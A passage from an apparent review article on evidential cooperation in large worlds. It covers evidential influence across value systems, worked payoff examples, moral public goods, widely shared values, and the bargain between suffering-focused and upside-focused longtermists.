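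Buhler's case is stronger against helping unfamiliar aliens than against cooperation between value systems found on Earth. A downside-focused person already knows that some people who take ECL seriously are upside-focused, and she knows roughly what they want. She still needs some reason to think that her choice is evidence about such people elsewhere. Buhler puts the burden of proof on anyone who would depart from their own values. But if a person has some reason to think she influences a known group who want something different, the presumption that they should get no weight also needs an argument.

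Buhler now thinks that DiGiovanni has made the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks the same probably holds for advanced superintelligences. Buhler's examples don't support a claim this broad, because they depend on human moods and limited knowledge. DiGiovanni also sketches a model of decision-making that supports a low ratio. But ECL makes no difference only if the ratio is low compared with the exchanges available. A person whose choices are ten times better evidence about her own side than about the other can still gain from doing the other side twenty times as much good as she gives up.

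### Betting on wide influence

In 2018 Treutlein proposed a wager in favor of assuming that our choices are evidence about agents with different values. If we don't know whether they are, perhaps we should act as if they are, because our choices matter most in that case. This wager concerns whom the evidence is about, while the evidentialist's wager concerns whether this kind of evidence counts at all. Buhler allows that the gains might be large even if only a tiny share of our counterparts have other values, as long as there are enough counterparts. He also reports that Gloor raised seemingly compelling objections to the wager.

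Many of the additional agents may share our values, which is a problem for the wager. Suppose a person can give up 1 unit for her own values to provide 5 units for someone else's, and others face the matching choice. The table uses invented numbers to show four possibilities for who would follow her if she cooperates.

| Followers who share her values | Followers with other values | Net effect on her values |
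|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | +4,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | +400,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | −95,000 |

Suppose she is 90% confident in the first row. If the remaining 10% goes to the second row, she can expect to lose 500 units by cooperating, so she should not cooperate. If it goes to the third row instead, she can expect to gain 39,100, and the wager succeeds. If it goes to the fourth row, she can expect to lose 10,400. She needs at least one follower with other values for every five who share hers, however many followers there are in total.

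Someone who favors the wager could reply that the third row is more plausible than the fourth. If only near-copies follow her, they will be relatively few and will mostly share her values. If looser similarities are enough, she has many more followers, and their values should be more varied. Whether this reply works depends on how closely values and ways of deciding go together, which is the original disagreement. The wager requires her to give some weight to the possibility that her influence is both wide and varied, though she need not be confident that values and ways of deciding are independent. She must also consider how much she would lose if her influence were wide but mostly confined to her own side.

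Our influence on exact copies affects what we should do if we also influence agents with other values, because each copy that follows us in cooperating withdraws effort from our own goals. Nguyen and Aldred write that influence on copies makes no difference to what we should do, since copies share our values. That is true if we influence nobody else.

### Whether a general commitment can help

Nguyen and Aldred accept that an agent who practices ECL may not influence everyone else who does. There may be several clusters of decision-making processes, with influence only within each cluster. Differences in knowledge can also prevent influence. If a distant superintelligence already knows everything about us and what we do, our actions may be fixed from its perspective, leaving it nothing to influence. They suggest that agents might avoid this by following the policy they would have chosen before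 learning so much, which is also how the players in Oesterheld's line can keep cooperating.

Influence might even run in only one direction. Suppose Alice has influence over Bob, Bob over Charlie, and Charlie over Alice. Nguyen and Aldred currently think that Alice should help Charlie. If she decides to help whoever has influence over her, this is evidence that Bob will do the same and therefore help Alice.

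One commenter on their article worries that ECL might undermine itself. Suppose a person is very similar to a distant agent, except that she takes ECL into account and the agent doesn't. Acting on ECL may break the correlation that gave her a reason to act, so she needs grounds for thinking that the correlation holds even once she takes it into account. A reply points out that ECL doesn't strictly require two agents to reason about each other. In principle, a person could do ECL with a rock if, by her own beliefs, the rock was more likely to fall given that she took some action. But this doesn't explain why a correlation with a real agent would survive when only one of the two thinks about ECL.

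Agents may also face such different options that it is unclear what would count as making the same choice. Nguyen and Aldred imagine an agent who can pay $1 to give us $10, while we can send that agent any amount we like. We don't know what amount would make the agent most likely to pay. If the agent can also give us $1 for free, we might regard that as the default, while the agent regards giving us nothing as the default. We and the agent would then have different ideas of what it means to cooperate. Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that such differences make ECL irrelevant.

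Nguyen and Aldred think an agent's choice can still be evidence about agents with different values, because they could all make the same abstract commitment to do their best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of the agents they practice ECL with. One civilization might carry this out by making art and another by relieving misery, but both would have made the same decision. For this to work, the commitment must be a natural idea for many different agents, it must be possible to make, and the agents must be in reasonably similar situations when they consider it. Nguyen and Aldred say they are optimistic about all three conditions but don't defend them in detail.

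Another commenter calls this a huge crux for how common and relevant ECL is. He finds the proposal plausible enough to raise his opinion of ECL somewhat, but is not convinced. Intending to help many value systems is not the same as ensuring that one's future self will do it. If he later faces a concrete choice and picks the option that is better for a broad range of values, he thinks this is evidence about agents who decide as he does in that situation. But if he knows that his later choice didn't result from the general commitment, it may be no evidence about whether agents in his present situation make that commitment. He says he finds the matter confusing and is not confident in this analysis.

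He could try to make himself more inclined to help, for instance by spending time in communities with different values. But he would be wary of letting a complicated philosophical argument he might later reject change his values irreversibly. Unlike an ideal agent, he can't commit to changing back if the argument turns out to be wrong. Measures like spending time in these communities might also fall well short of the full commitment. And the more specific the measures are, the more unusual his decision becomes, so fewer agents elsewhere are making a similar one.

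## Spending more on widely shared values

A person who commits to helping distant agents still has to decide what to do for them. Oesterheld concedes that he cannot derive a position on abortion, the death penalty or mass surveillance from ECL, because we know too little about what those agents want. But she may not need to know everything they want. If she can find a few concerns that most of them share, she can help a great many of them at once by putting more effort there. If she shares those concerns, she also benefits directly. Oesterheld thinks ECL may make widely shared values somewhat more important for everyone who takes part, though he does not find the case entirely clear.

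Widely shared values are those that a large fraction of participants hold. They differ from universe-wide values, since someone who wants every galaxy full of chess players has a universe-wide value that hardly anyone shares. Many agents can also have the same kind of motive without sharing a value. Parents on many planets may love their children, but they love different children, and no single action helps them all. Oesterheld says much the same about loyalty and respect for authority, since people in different societies are loyal to different groups and respect different leaders.

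### Why a compromise favors shared concerns

Oesterheld imagines people who all care about justice, welfare and freedom, but who also each have private concerns, such as their own interests or their own tribe. These people could gain by cooperating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each of 100 agents has one unit of resources, and puts a weight of 0.6 on a private concern and 0.4 on a concern they all share. Each agent gets 0.6 if everyone spends on their private concern, but 40 if everyone spends on the shared one, because each of the 100 units is then worth 0.4 to every agent.

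Under the compromise, private concerns together keep the same 60% of the total weight as before. But that weight is divided among a hundred concerns, and a unit spent on one usually does nothing for the other 99. It adds 0.6 to the sum of everyone's values, while a unit spent on the shared concern adds 40.

An agent who switches alone loses 0.2, because she gets 0.4 from her unit instead of 0.6. She gains 0.4 for each other agent who switches. Switching is therefore better for her if it leads her to expect more than 0.5 additional switches among the other 99 agents, which means raising her probability that each one switches by more than about 0.5 percentage points. The threshold is this low partly because she values what she produces after switching, whereas a suffering reducer who makes art for others places no value on the art.

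However, private concerns may not have a fixed weight. Oesterheld suggests that most people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. If each of the 100 agents needs 0.8 units for her private concern before she cares about anything else, cooperation can shift only 20 units in total to shared values, and it can shift none if each needs more than one unit.

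Some agents may care only about their private concerns. Such an agent gets 1 when everyone spends privately and nothing when everyone switches to shared concerns, so cooperation on these terms makes her worse off. If she alone stays out, the others lose little, since each still gets 39.6. If most distant agents are like her, there is little to gain from cooperating.

Oesterheld also points out that many private concerns are no more common than their opposites, which further weakens the case for devoting resources to them. Marxism, Islam and the United States all have many admirers but also many opponents, so it is unclear whether the compromise would favor promoting any of them.

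A few widely shared values are about other people's private values. Many people want cultural traditions to survive, including traditions that are not their own. But Oesterheld thinks this wish is usually weak, and that people usually put their other values first when they conflict with it. For example, few people would defend human sacrifice just because it is traditional.

### A million people with a galaxy each

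*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, develops the same idea with much larger numbers. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. In the paper's model, a million people each decide what to do with a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something they all value, perhaps civilizations of happy people. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and places almost no value on simulations of anyone else. Twice as much of either good is worth twice as much to her.

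If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets one galaxy's worth of what she likes best, which we can count as 1 unit of value. If everyone chooses the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something she values a thousandth as much, or 1,000 units. Cooperation benefits everyone because the number of people, a million, is larger than the factor by which each prefers her private good, a thousand. With a thousand people, cooperating would make no difference, and with 500 it would halve the value each person gets.

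A person who switches alone gives up 1 and gets 0.001. To break even, she needs about a thousand of the others to switch too, so her evidential influence on each must be about 0.1%. If it is 1%, she can expect about 10,000 of them to switch and gets roughly ten times what she gives up.

Without such influence, each person does best if everyone else pays for the shared good while she keeps her simulations. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can overcome this. In one calculation, 100 million people can each sign a contract to pay $1 toward a shared good, and the contract takes effect only if 90% of them sign. If each person values a dollar spent on the shared good 0.001% as much as a dollar spent on her private goods, a successful contract is worth $900 to her. Yet the contract has only a 0.001% chance of taking effect, because everyone is tempted to let the others sign. Governments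 can solve the problem by taxing people, so Forethought favors distributing power widely while keeping some government able to collect taxes.

ECL would solve this problem without enforcement. If a person plans to keep her simulations while others give theirs up, her plan is evidence that people who reason as she does will keep theirs too, just as it was when Dennis exempted himself.

The distribution of power would also matter less. Forethought shows why it matters otherwise with a world of $100 trillion and people who all have the utility function

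*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Here *x* is what a person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what she spends on simulations of herself, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. She values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. The last row of the table applies the same function to ECL.

| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
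|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people with equal shares who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with equal shares who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| One person who owns everything and expects ten billion distant owners to follow her | $100 | $0 | The rest |

When ten billion people act together, each dollar a person gives to the shared good means that ten billion dollars go to it. This is worth 0.05 to her, twice what she gets from spending a dollar on simulations. On Earth, this requires billions of people with resources of their own and some way to coordinate them. With ECL, even a dictator could have enough partners, because the partners can live on other planets.

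The model also shows that large gains don't require diminishing returns. Earlier, a queen who wanted only paperclips and a king who wanted only staples had little or nothing to offer each other. Forethought agrees that gains are limited when two parties want different things and each values every additional unit as much as the last. Even if the queen and the king each got 99.999% of the possible value in both their galaxies, each would get only about twice as much as before. But if they and enough other rulers also cared slightly about some third thing, they could all gain far more by producing it.

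### Copies and other counterparts

The 0.1% threshold assumes that nobody else wants simulations of the same person. In a large universe, some of the agents who follow her may be exact copies who want those simulations too. Forethought therefore compares the number of correlated agents who share her public concern with the number who share her private one, ideally weighting each agent by how strongly their choices correlate with hers. She should switch to the public good only if this ratio exceeds the factor by which she prefers her private good. Suppose a million agents follow her and 10,000 of them are copies who value one another's simulations. The ratio is then only 100, so she should keep making simulations even though many agents would follow her if she switched.

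Whether copies count against cooperating depends on why she wants the simulations. If she cares only about her own consumption, even an exact copy has a different goal, because it cares about its own. She and her copies can then all gain by contributing to something they all value. So even if Buhler is right to suspect that a person's choices are evidence mainly about agents who share her values, ECL could give a partly selfish person a reason to be less selfish.

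For private concerns that other agents can share, such as a particular ideology, the ratio again depends on how closely agents' values correlate with their ways of making decisions. Forethought's writers disagree about this, but they suggest encouraging ECL because the gains could be enormous. If the ratio is very high, each dollar a person moves away from simulations could be matched by more than $10³⁰ from her counterparts, though this is not an estimate the writers agree on.

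### Why people might not switch

Forethought notes that people rarely move much of their spending from themselves to charity when they learn that some charities are far more effective than they thought. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed share of their resources for shared concerns. If someone's preferences really work like this, a thousandfold increase in what her contribution achieves gives her no reason to contribute more.

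Finnveden accepts Oesterheld's argument for widely shared values but at first saw no decision that it would change. He doubts that ECL would shift him much further from selfishness toward altruism, because he feels that learning how large the future could be has already moved him about as far as abstract arguments about high stakes can.

Forethought expects people to be more responsive once they are extremely rich, because they would soon satisfy the wishes that have diminishing returns and spend most of their resources on whatever they still value in proportion to its quantity. This is a reason to expect the argument to matter more for future owners of galaxies than for people deciding where to donate this year. But Forethought is very unsure what people will want by then. It tried several other plausible kinds of preferences and found that coordination never reduced spending on shared goods,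 though it sometimes made no difference.

Spending more on shared goods isn't always an improvement. People might agree on punishing wrongdoers excessively, or on turning large parts of space into nature preserves. Forethought regards the first as harmful and the second as worthless, and would rather people spent those resources on themselves. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. A group that cooperates on shared goals may also be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. Forethought thinks the members would still benefit overall by their own values, but warns that downside-focused agents would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

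People might also settle on a concern that only some others share. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a benefit to her nation a hundred times as much as an equal amount of a good that everyone wants. Of 10 billion people, a billion belong to her nation and feel the same way. She does ten times better by cooperating with her fellow nationalists than by cooperating with everyone. In ECL, a person likewise has to multiply how much she cares about each concern by how many of her followers share it, so a narrow concern can take priority if she cares about it enough.

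### Which values might be common

If people will put resources into almost anything that enough of them value a little, their shared values may matter more than how altruistic they are. Oesterheld sees two ways to find out what distant agents value. We can look at the values of people on Earth, particularly those open to ECL, or study the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. He recommends combining the two by starting with human values and asking which ones evolution would tend to favor elsewhere and which are accidents.

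Oesterheld considers only what people want for places far from them, because distant agents can't affect things like how a person's friends treat one another. He includes every such preference that guides an agent's actions, whether or not the agent would call it moral.

Evolution gives some evidence about what aliens value. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who can return a favor. He also expects their values to be messy, like human values, and so not to fit a single simple theory. But many participants may be artificial intelligences or digital copies of evolved minds, whose values could differ from those of the species that made them. Some civilizations may also destroy themselves or never leave their planets, and Oesterheld thinks their values should get less weight.

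To learn about likely participants, he looks at how people respond to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box and leave a small, certain prize behind. People who take only the closed box usually do so because they treat their choice as evidence, which ECL also requires. A survey of philosophers was of little use because their answers to Newcomb's problem correlated only weakly with their other views (coefficients of about 0.15 at most) and hardly at all with their answers to a standard moral dilemma.

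The 2012 and 2013 surveys of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, were more informative. About ten times as many members chose only the closed box as chose both. Surveys of this and related communities also show that members are overwhelmingly liberal and care more about animals than the average person in Western industrialized countries.

Oesterheld calls this very weak evidence. People who adopt an odd idea early may be unusual even within their own civilization, much as the few people who used computers in 1970 were very different from the average user today. He also notes that cooperation offers more to people whose values differ from their neighbors'. If such people are more likely to take part in ECL, participants may have less in common with each other than their civilizations do.

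People who try to guess what others would value after careful thought are likely to favor their own views. Oesterheld gives himself as an example. He might decide that deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, would support intervening in it if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But they could decide that he would love nature if he spent more time outdoors, and then spread nature to other planets on his behalf. Since he would not want others to interpret his values this way, he has reason not to do the same to them.

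### Whether people want distant societies to be caring

Oesterheld's direct evidence about what people want from distant societies comes mainly from research into how people imagine the future. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as successful action on climate change, legal marijuana or more power for a particular religious group, and rated how it would differ from today's society in crime, technology, and people's values and character. Bain and colleagues then compared these ratings with participants' present attitudes, such as their willingness to act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician.

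Only benevolence (how warm and moral people would be) consistently predicted those attitudes, while competence did not. If most agents want distant societies to consist of kind people, even apart from how happy those people are, ECL could have surprising consequences for utilitarians. Oesterheld knows of no explicit discussion of this view in moral philosophy.

Oesterheld lists several reasons for caution. Bain and colleagues did not ask how well off people would be overall, so participants may have treated kindness as a sign of general welfare. People also disagree about what counts as moral behavior, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim might picture very different benevolent societies. The studies averaged only about 74 participants each. The results are also correlations, so they may partly reflect people expecting a policy to make society nicer because they already support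 it. He treats the findings as an illustration and does not think they should significantly affect what anyone does now.

Later research supports part of the result. It suggests that many people want a more benevolent society, but that they want other things too. *How the co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action* surveyed about 6,000 people in 24 countries, most of them students. People were again more willing to act on climate change if they thought it would lead to a more caring and moral community, and this link was fairly consistent across countries. But economic and scientific progress mattered about as much, and had the strongest link of any expected benefit to political and personal action. A 2025 review, *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics*, also concludes that people around the world act for futures in which they expect more community cohesion, though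 countries differ significantly.

Experiments have been less encouraging. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* reports two experiments with 1,664 participants in the United States, partly modeled on earlier work by Bain's group. Participants read texts that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risks, the economy, the community or public health. Emphasizing community did not reliably increase support. This makes it harder to infer from the correlations that a wish for a kinder society drives people's choices. Participants may still care whether a society is kind, however, since they may not have believed the text or may have already made up their minds.

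All these studies concern human societies, usually the participants' own. Oesterheld uses construal-level theory to extend the results to aliens. According to this theory, people think more abstractly about anything psychologically distant, whether in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. If these kinds of distance all have the same effect, people's wishes for 2050 should resemble their wishes for other planets.

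A large replication in 2026 gives little support to this step. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. They found that distance in time increased abstract thinking by 0.08 standard deviations and distance in space by 0.04, compared with 0.92 and 0.55 in the original studies. Unlikely events had no clear effect. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, but this effect disappeared once they accounted for how positive the answer options sounded.

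In a published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory blame inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. They also found an effect of distance in time, both when they reanalyzed some of the data and when they ran a new study. Even if they are right about time, Oesterheld needs the other kinds of distance to work the same way, because aliens are also far away and socially unlike us. What people want for their own country in 2050 is therefore still weak evidence of what they want for other civilizations, and even weaker evidence of what aliens want for ours.

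Agreement among people on Earth can also be misleading. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that these are useful for many different goals. Someone who wants wealth only as a means to her own ends gains nothing when strangers in another galaxy get rich and spend their money on other ends. A good candidate for extra spending must be something many agents want for its own sake, wherever it occurs. Finnveden thinks the argument might change present priorities in only one case, concern about suffering, which may be more common across the universe than any particular idea of a good future.

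## Whether reducing suffering gains priority

Some people think a good future is much harder to describe than a bad one. In their view, a bad future only has to contain suffering, while a good one has to get many things right at once, many of which humans care about only because of accidents of human history. Finnveden gives the example of Yudkowsky, who has written that he would prefer that beings with experiences anything like seeing red or green not feel pain, but that "Happiness I value highly is more complicated."

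If someone has this outlook, many more aliens probably share her concern about suffering than her picture of a good future. They could all gain if each shifted some effort toward reducing suffering, which they all value, and away from visions that few of the others want. This is the general argument for prioritizing shared values, applied to a concern that may be unusually common.

### The factor of five

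Finnveden estimates the size of the effect by comparing how many agents would follow her in each kind of work. If she works toward her favorite future, the response depends on how many agents share that goal, weighted by their power, and on her average evidential influence over them. If she works to reduce suffering, it depends on the same factors for the agents who share her view of suffering. Suppose that ten times as many agents share her view of suffering as share her favorite future, but that her influence on them is on average half as strong because they are less like her. ECL then multiplies the value of suffering-focused work, relative to work toward her favorite future, by 10 × ½, or five.

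For example, if a million agents share her vision and she has a 2% influence on each, she can expect 20,000 more of them to work toward it. If ten million share her concern about suffering and she has a 1% influence on each, she can expect 100,000 more to work on reducing it.

Finnveden says he has thought less about this implication than about any other on his list, and he chose the ten and the half only for illustration. The two numbers are also linked, because anyone who shares her whole vision presumably shares her concern about suffering, so the ten million include the original million. The original million supply 20,000 of the 100,000 new suffering reducers. The other 80,000 must come from the remaining nine million, which requires an influence of about 0.9% on each, or 44% of her influence on the closest group. If her influence on the nine million were only 10% of her influence on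 the closest group, the low end of Finnveden's guess for people with different values, the factor would fall to 1.9. If it were zero, the factor would be 1 and ECL would make no difference. Buhler's doubts about influence across value systems therefore weaken this argument for reducing suffering but don't reverse it.

Even multiplying the relative value of reducing suffering by five would leave many people's priorities unchanged. Someone who thought her best project for creating a good future was 20 times as valuable as her best project for reducing suffering would still consider it four times as valuable, but someone who started with a ratio of three would switch to reducing suffering.

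In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor explains that a person can count as upside-focused simply because she thinks it is easier in practice to bring about good things than to prevent bad ones. This belief matters most for people near the boundary between upside-focused and downside-focused views, and anyone who accepts the asymmetry may already be fairly close to it. If good futures are fragile and bad ones come in many forms, such a person has reason to be pessimistic about the average future. Gloor estimates that a nearly ideal future is about 40 times less likely than one in which space colonization leads to much less happiness.

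### Who else cares about suffering

The factor depends on how many agents care about suffering beyond their own kind, and the evidence from humans is mixed. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-loving aliens who look ugly to us and who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens every year. He thinks most people might not care about this civilization. Some might care only about the intelligent aliens and conclude that things are going very well there. But he suspects that many of those who do care about such distant, ugly aliens would also care about the victims.

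He also has the impression that most people in Western countries would like to abolish bullfighting, even though most don't care enough about animals to become vegetarians. Many people may thus oppose cruelty as long as stopping it requires little sacrifice from them. Distant agents with similar attitudes would be glad if we reduced suffering, but they might not give up much to reduce it themselves. Counting everyone who dislikes suffering would then overstate how much a suffering reducer can expect in return.

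Other agents may want certain kinds of suffering to occur. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, lists ways a superintelligent AI could create vast suffering while doing exactly what its makers intended. The makers might want to punish an outgroup, as religious fundamentalists might want to punish sinners, or they might not care about unfamiliar minds, such as animals in a simulation. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly warns that present-day societies' neglect of some kinds of suffering could become permanent if powerful AI systems adopted those societies' current values.

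If agents elsewhere are like this, indifferent ones add nothing to the case for reducing suffering, and punitive ones weaken it when they think the victims deserve to suffer. Most punitive agents presumably still object when the innocent suffer. So the concern that many agents share may be narrower than a suffering reducer's, and cover mainly undeserved suffering in fairly familiar minds. People who worry about insects or small digital minds should expect fewer agents to share their concern. Oesterheld, whose own values are mainly utilitarian, says he is unsure what to count as morally relevant suffering in minds that small.

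Finnveden also weights agents by their power. A civilization that refuses to use any technology that might cause suffering could expand more slowly than one without this restriction. Suffering reducers could then be numerous but control few resources.

The asymmetry also disappears for people whose positive values are simple. A classical utilitarian wants pleasure to exist and cares little what form it takes. If Finnveden is right that about a third of evolved civilizations' universe-wide values would agree with such simple values, then concern about suffering could be at most three times as common, even if it were universal. The factor therefore could not exceed three if all these values had equal influence.

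The factor could still be above one if more agents care about preventing suffering than about creating pleasure. Gloor reports that many people, though not all, find on reflection that suffering is much stronger than happiness, at least within the limits of human biology. He offers two explanations. The first is that natural selection may have had more reason to stop animals from giving themselves unlimited pleasure than unlimited pain, since few would choose the pain anyway. In that case, other evolved species probably experience the same imbalance, but advanced technology could remove it. The second is that creating happiness will never be as urgent as relieving extreme suffering, however intense the happiness becomes. The factor depends on which of these views distant agents come to hold, and human introspection is weak evidence about that.

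### What a suffering reducer gives up

ECL has the opposite effect on people who already care only about suffering. If they accept it, they have to give weight to happiness, art, knowledge, survival and whatever else the other participants want. Their values are more extreme than those of ordinary utilitarians, whom Oesterheld already considers extreme because they care only about welfare, whereas most participants presumably care about many other things as well.

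The same compromise can lead some people to give suffering more weight and others to give it less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of participants care only about suffering. The other 95% each give suffering a fifth of their concern and devote the rest to one of ten equally common visions of a good future. If everyone adopts the average of these values, the weights change as follows:

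| Concern | Pure suffering reducer, before | Typical participant, before | Everyone, in the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing suffering | 100% | 20% | 24% |
| The typical participant's own vision | 0% | 80% | 7.6% |
| The other nine visions together | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |

Before the compromise, the typical participant gives her own vision four times as much weight as suffering. In the compromise, suffering gets about three times as much weight as her vision. The pure suffering reducer now gives three quarters of the weight to things she didn't care about before. She should give up one unit of suffering reduction whenever this adds more than about 3.2 units to any one of the ten visions. If each person's choices are better evidence about people who share her values than about others, both participants should stay closer to their original weights.

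A project that served all ten visions would count about three times as much as an equally large reduction in suffering. Human survival might be such a project if nearly everyone valued it for its own sake. If people value survival only as a means to their own vision, it benefits far fewer of them, because a surviving civilization can't carry out all ten in full.

Gloor reaches a similar conclusion about survival from ordinary moral cooperation. He considers most efforts to prevent human extinction unpromising and possibly harmful from a purely downside-focused perspective, since a surviving civilization might spread suffering through space. But he thinks more people come to hold upside-focused or strongly extinction-averse values after grappling with the arguments. He therefore accepts preventing extinction as part of a fair compromise and says that downside-focused people should not make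 extinction more likely. In return, he recommends some extra work on suffering risks (s-risks), the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, to offset the harm that downside-focused people can expect from survival.

### The bargain between the two camps

As far as other humans' values are concerned, Finnveden expects ECL to matter most for upside- and downside-focused longtermists, who judge actions mainly by their effects on the distant future. He recommends that they take high-leverage opportunities to help each other and avoid actions that benefit their own values but considerably harm the other side's. He also thinks they should choose their work somewhat less by their values and more by what they are comparatively good at.

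In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor proposes much the same rule for dealing with any other value system. He considers it sensible even for people who don't accept ECL, but expects it to capture only part of the possible gains. Among other things, he suggests spending an hour each month thinking about how to help a randomly chosen value system, because the opportunities that take the fewest resources are likely to be the best.

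Suppose in some future 99% of people will be very happy and 1% will suffer terribly from a specific problem. Gloor points out that a targeted solution that removed the suffering and left the rest intact would be good according to almost every value system. Preventing the whole future would prevent just as much suffering, but it would be good according to very few. Under the bargain, a downside-focused person should look for the targeted solution even if preventing the future would be easier for her.

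Upside-focused people may be able to help reduce suffering while giving up only a modest amount of what they value. In his 2016 paper, Gloor considers an AI that fills space with happy minds and causes suffering as a side effect, for instance in the machinery it uses to spread. Alone, the AI might ignore this suffering because every precaution would take resources away from happiness. Gloor thinks if it cooperated with suffering reducers, it might prevent most of the suffering while giving up no more than about 15% of the happiness.

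Suffering reducers may have to give up more to accommodate upside-focused people than the reverse. Many upside-focused people want a flourishing civilization that spreads across many galaxies, while someone who cares only about suffering would prefer a small paradise on Earth, because expansion brings risks. She gives up less by helping where those risks are low, as when the suffering reducer in Oesterheld's example founds a happy society in a region with little suffering left. The terms of the bargain therefore depend on how often distant suffering reducers are in such a position.

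The smaller camp also risks getting less than its share. Most members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, appear to hold upside-focused views. If all cooperators simply choose projects that benefit many value systems, they will rarely help the smaller camp. Like Oesterheld, Gloor would give extra weight to values that are hard to benefit. But this helps only when a good opportunity arises, and he finds it difficult to identify projects that reliably and substantially reduce future suffering.

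He warns against what he calls superrationalizing, in which people follow a rule that favors their own values while thinking it is impartial. Members of a majority may be content to look only at the most obvious projects because those projects suit them. Distant minorities have no such reason, so the majority can't expect them to follow the same rule.

Finnveden adds that even if each side values the other's goals as much as its own, the division of total effort should perhaps reflect how many people sympathetic to ECL hold each side's values. If one side is less common on Earth than among such people elsewhere, its goals should then get more effort here than is proportional to its numbers on Earth.

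In ECL, the reward for a concession comes from distant agents, so the people on Earth who benefit from it need not do anything in return. Someone who privately thinks ECL is nonsense could therefore pretend to accept it to get help from others. Gloor considers that a terrible idea, partly because it would damage the community's thinking.

The bargain makes less difference to people who already sympathize with both camps. Finnveden, who is one of them, says it has little effect on his overall view.

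### Avoiding the worst outcomes

People who disagree about what future to create may still agree about what to avoid. Gloor's 2016 paper proposed applying this to AI safety. For a superintelligent AI to bring about an excellent future, the right people have to build it, work out which values it should have, give it those values, and prevent many hard-to-anticipate kinds of failure. Gloor argued that it might be much easier to ensure that a failure does not lead to vast suffering. He called such precautions "fail-safe" measures.

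One of his ideas is a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests. Another is to give experimental AI systems a goal that is useful for research and would lead to a decent outcome if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

Oesterheld sees ECL as a further reason for this kind of work. Some people want to fill the universe with concentrated pleasure and others want human civilizations without poverty or disease, but nearly all regard premature death, suffering, war and extinction as bad. He also suggests that people think more abstractly about disasters that destroy their own civilization, which may bring their judgments closer to what distant agents want for us. This second reason relies on construal-level theory, for which the evidence is disputed.

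His list of bad outcomes includes extinction, which some suffering-focused people would leave out. He says that fail-safe work based on ECL would focus less on suffering than the earlier work by the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk). He notes that researchers had struggled to do anything concrete in this area, despite general arguments that avoiding bad outcomes should be easier than giving an AI exactly the right values. He considers the approach worth investigating but unlikely to be a top priority.

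Suffering-focused researchers have continued to look for common ground. Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe preventing s-risks as a common interest of many value systems. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* likewise suggests that people with diverse views want to avoid the very worst futures by a safe margin.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that common ground on s-risks doesn't make them everyone's priority. The worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so preventing them is worth less to people who expect a surviving civilization to be very good. However, the guide argues that additional work on s-risks may be especially valuable because few people do it.

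In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) looks for projects that both camps can support. He leaves out pure extinction prevention because suffering-focused people disagree about it. He suggests widening people's concern for other sentient beings, preventing large conflicts, handling powerful technologies cautiously and protecting political systems from permanent totalitarian rule. Neither his case nor most of Gloor's case for moral cooperation depends on distant agents. The two camps therefore have good reasons to cooperate even if ECL is wrong, but ECL changes less for anyone who already acts on those reasons.

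In a fundraising appeal for 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that ECL has a different implication. It said that if people should promote the values of many agents across the universe, it becomes much more important that AI systems, even those with the values their makers intended, cooperate well with agents whose values differ from theirs. Cooper was then working on what ECL implies for priorities, but the organization said she had not yet written up many of her ideas.

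By 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was working mainly on reducing conflict and promoting cooperation among powerful AI systems. Its *2025 Plans* also included research into when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. Anyone who hopes to help distant suffering reducers faces the same question, because she can agree with them that suffering is bad and still not know which projects would reduce it.

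## Moral advocacy and contests over whose values prevail

Someone who wants to reduce suffering can try to persuade other people to care about it more, instead of working on it directly. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* gives two reasons this might be worthwhile. The advocate's influence on people's values might last, and so affect what her society or its successor does in the far future. The people she persuades may also start working on the problems she cares about most. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fairly small amounts of money and time could change which beings people take into account.

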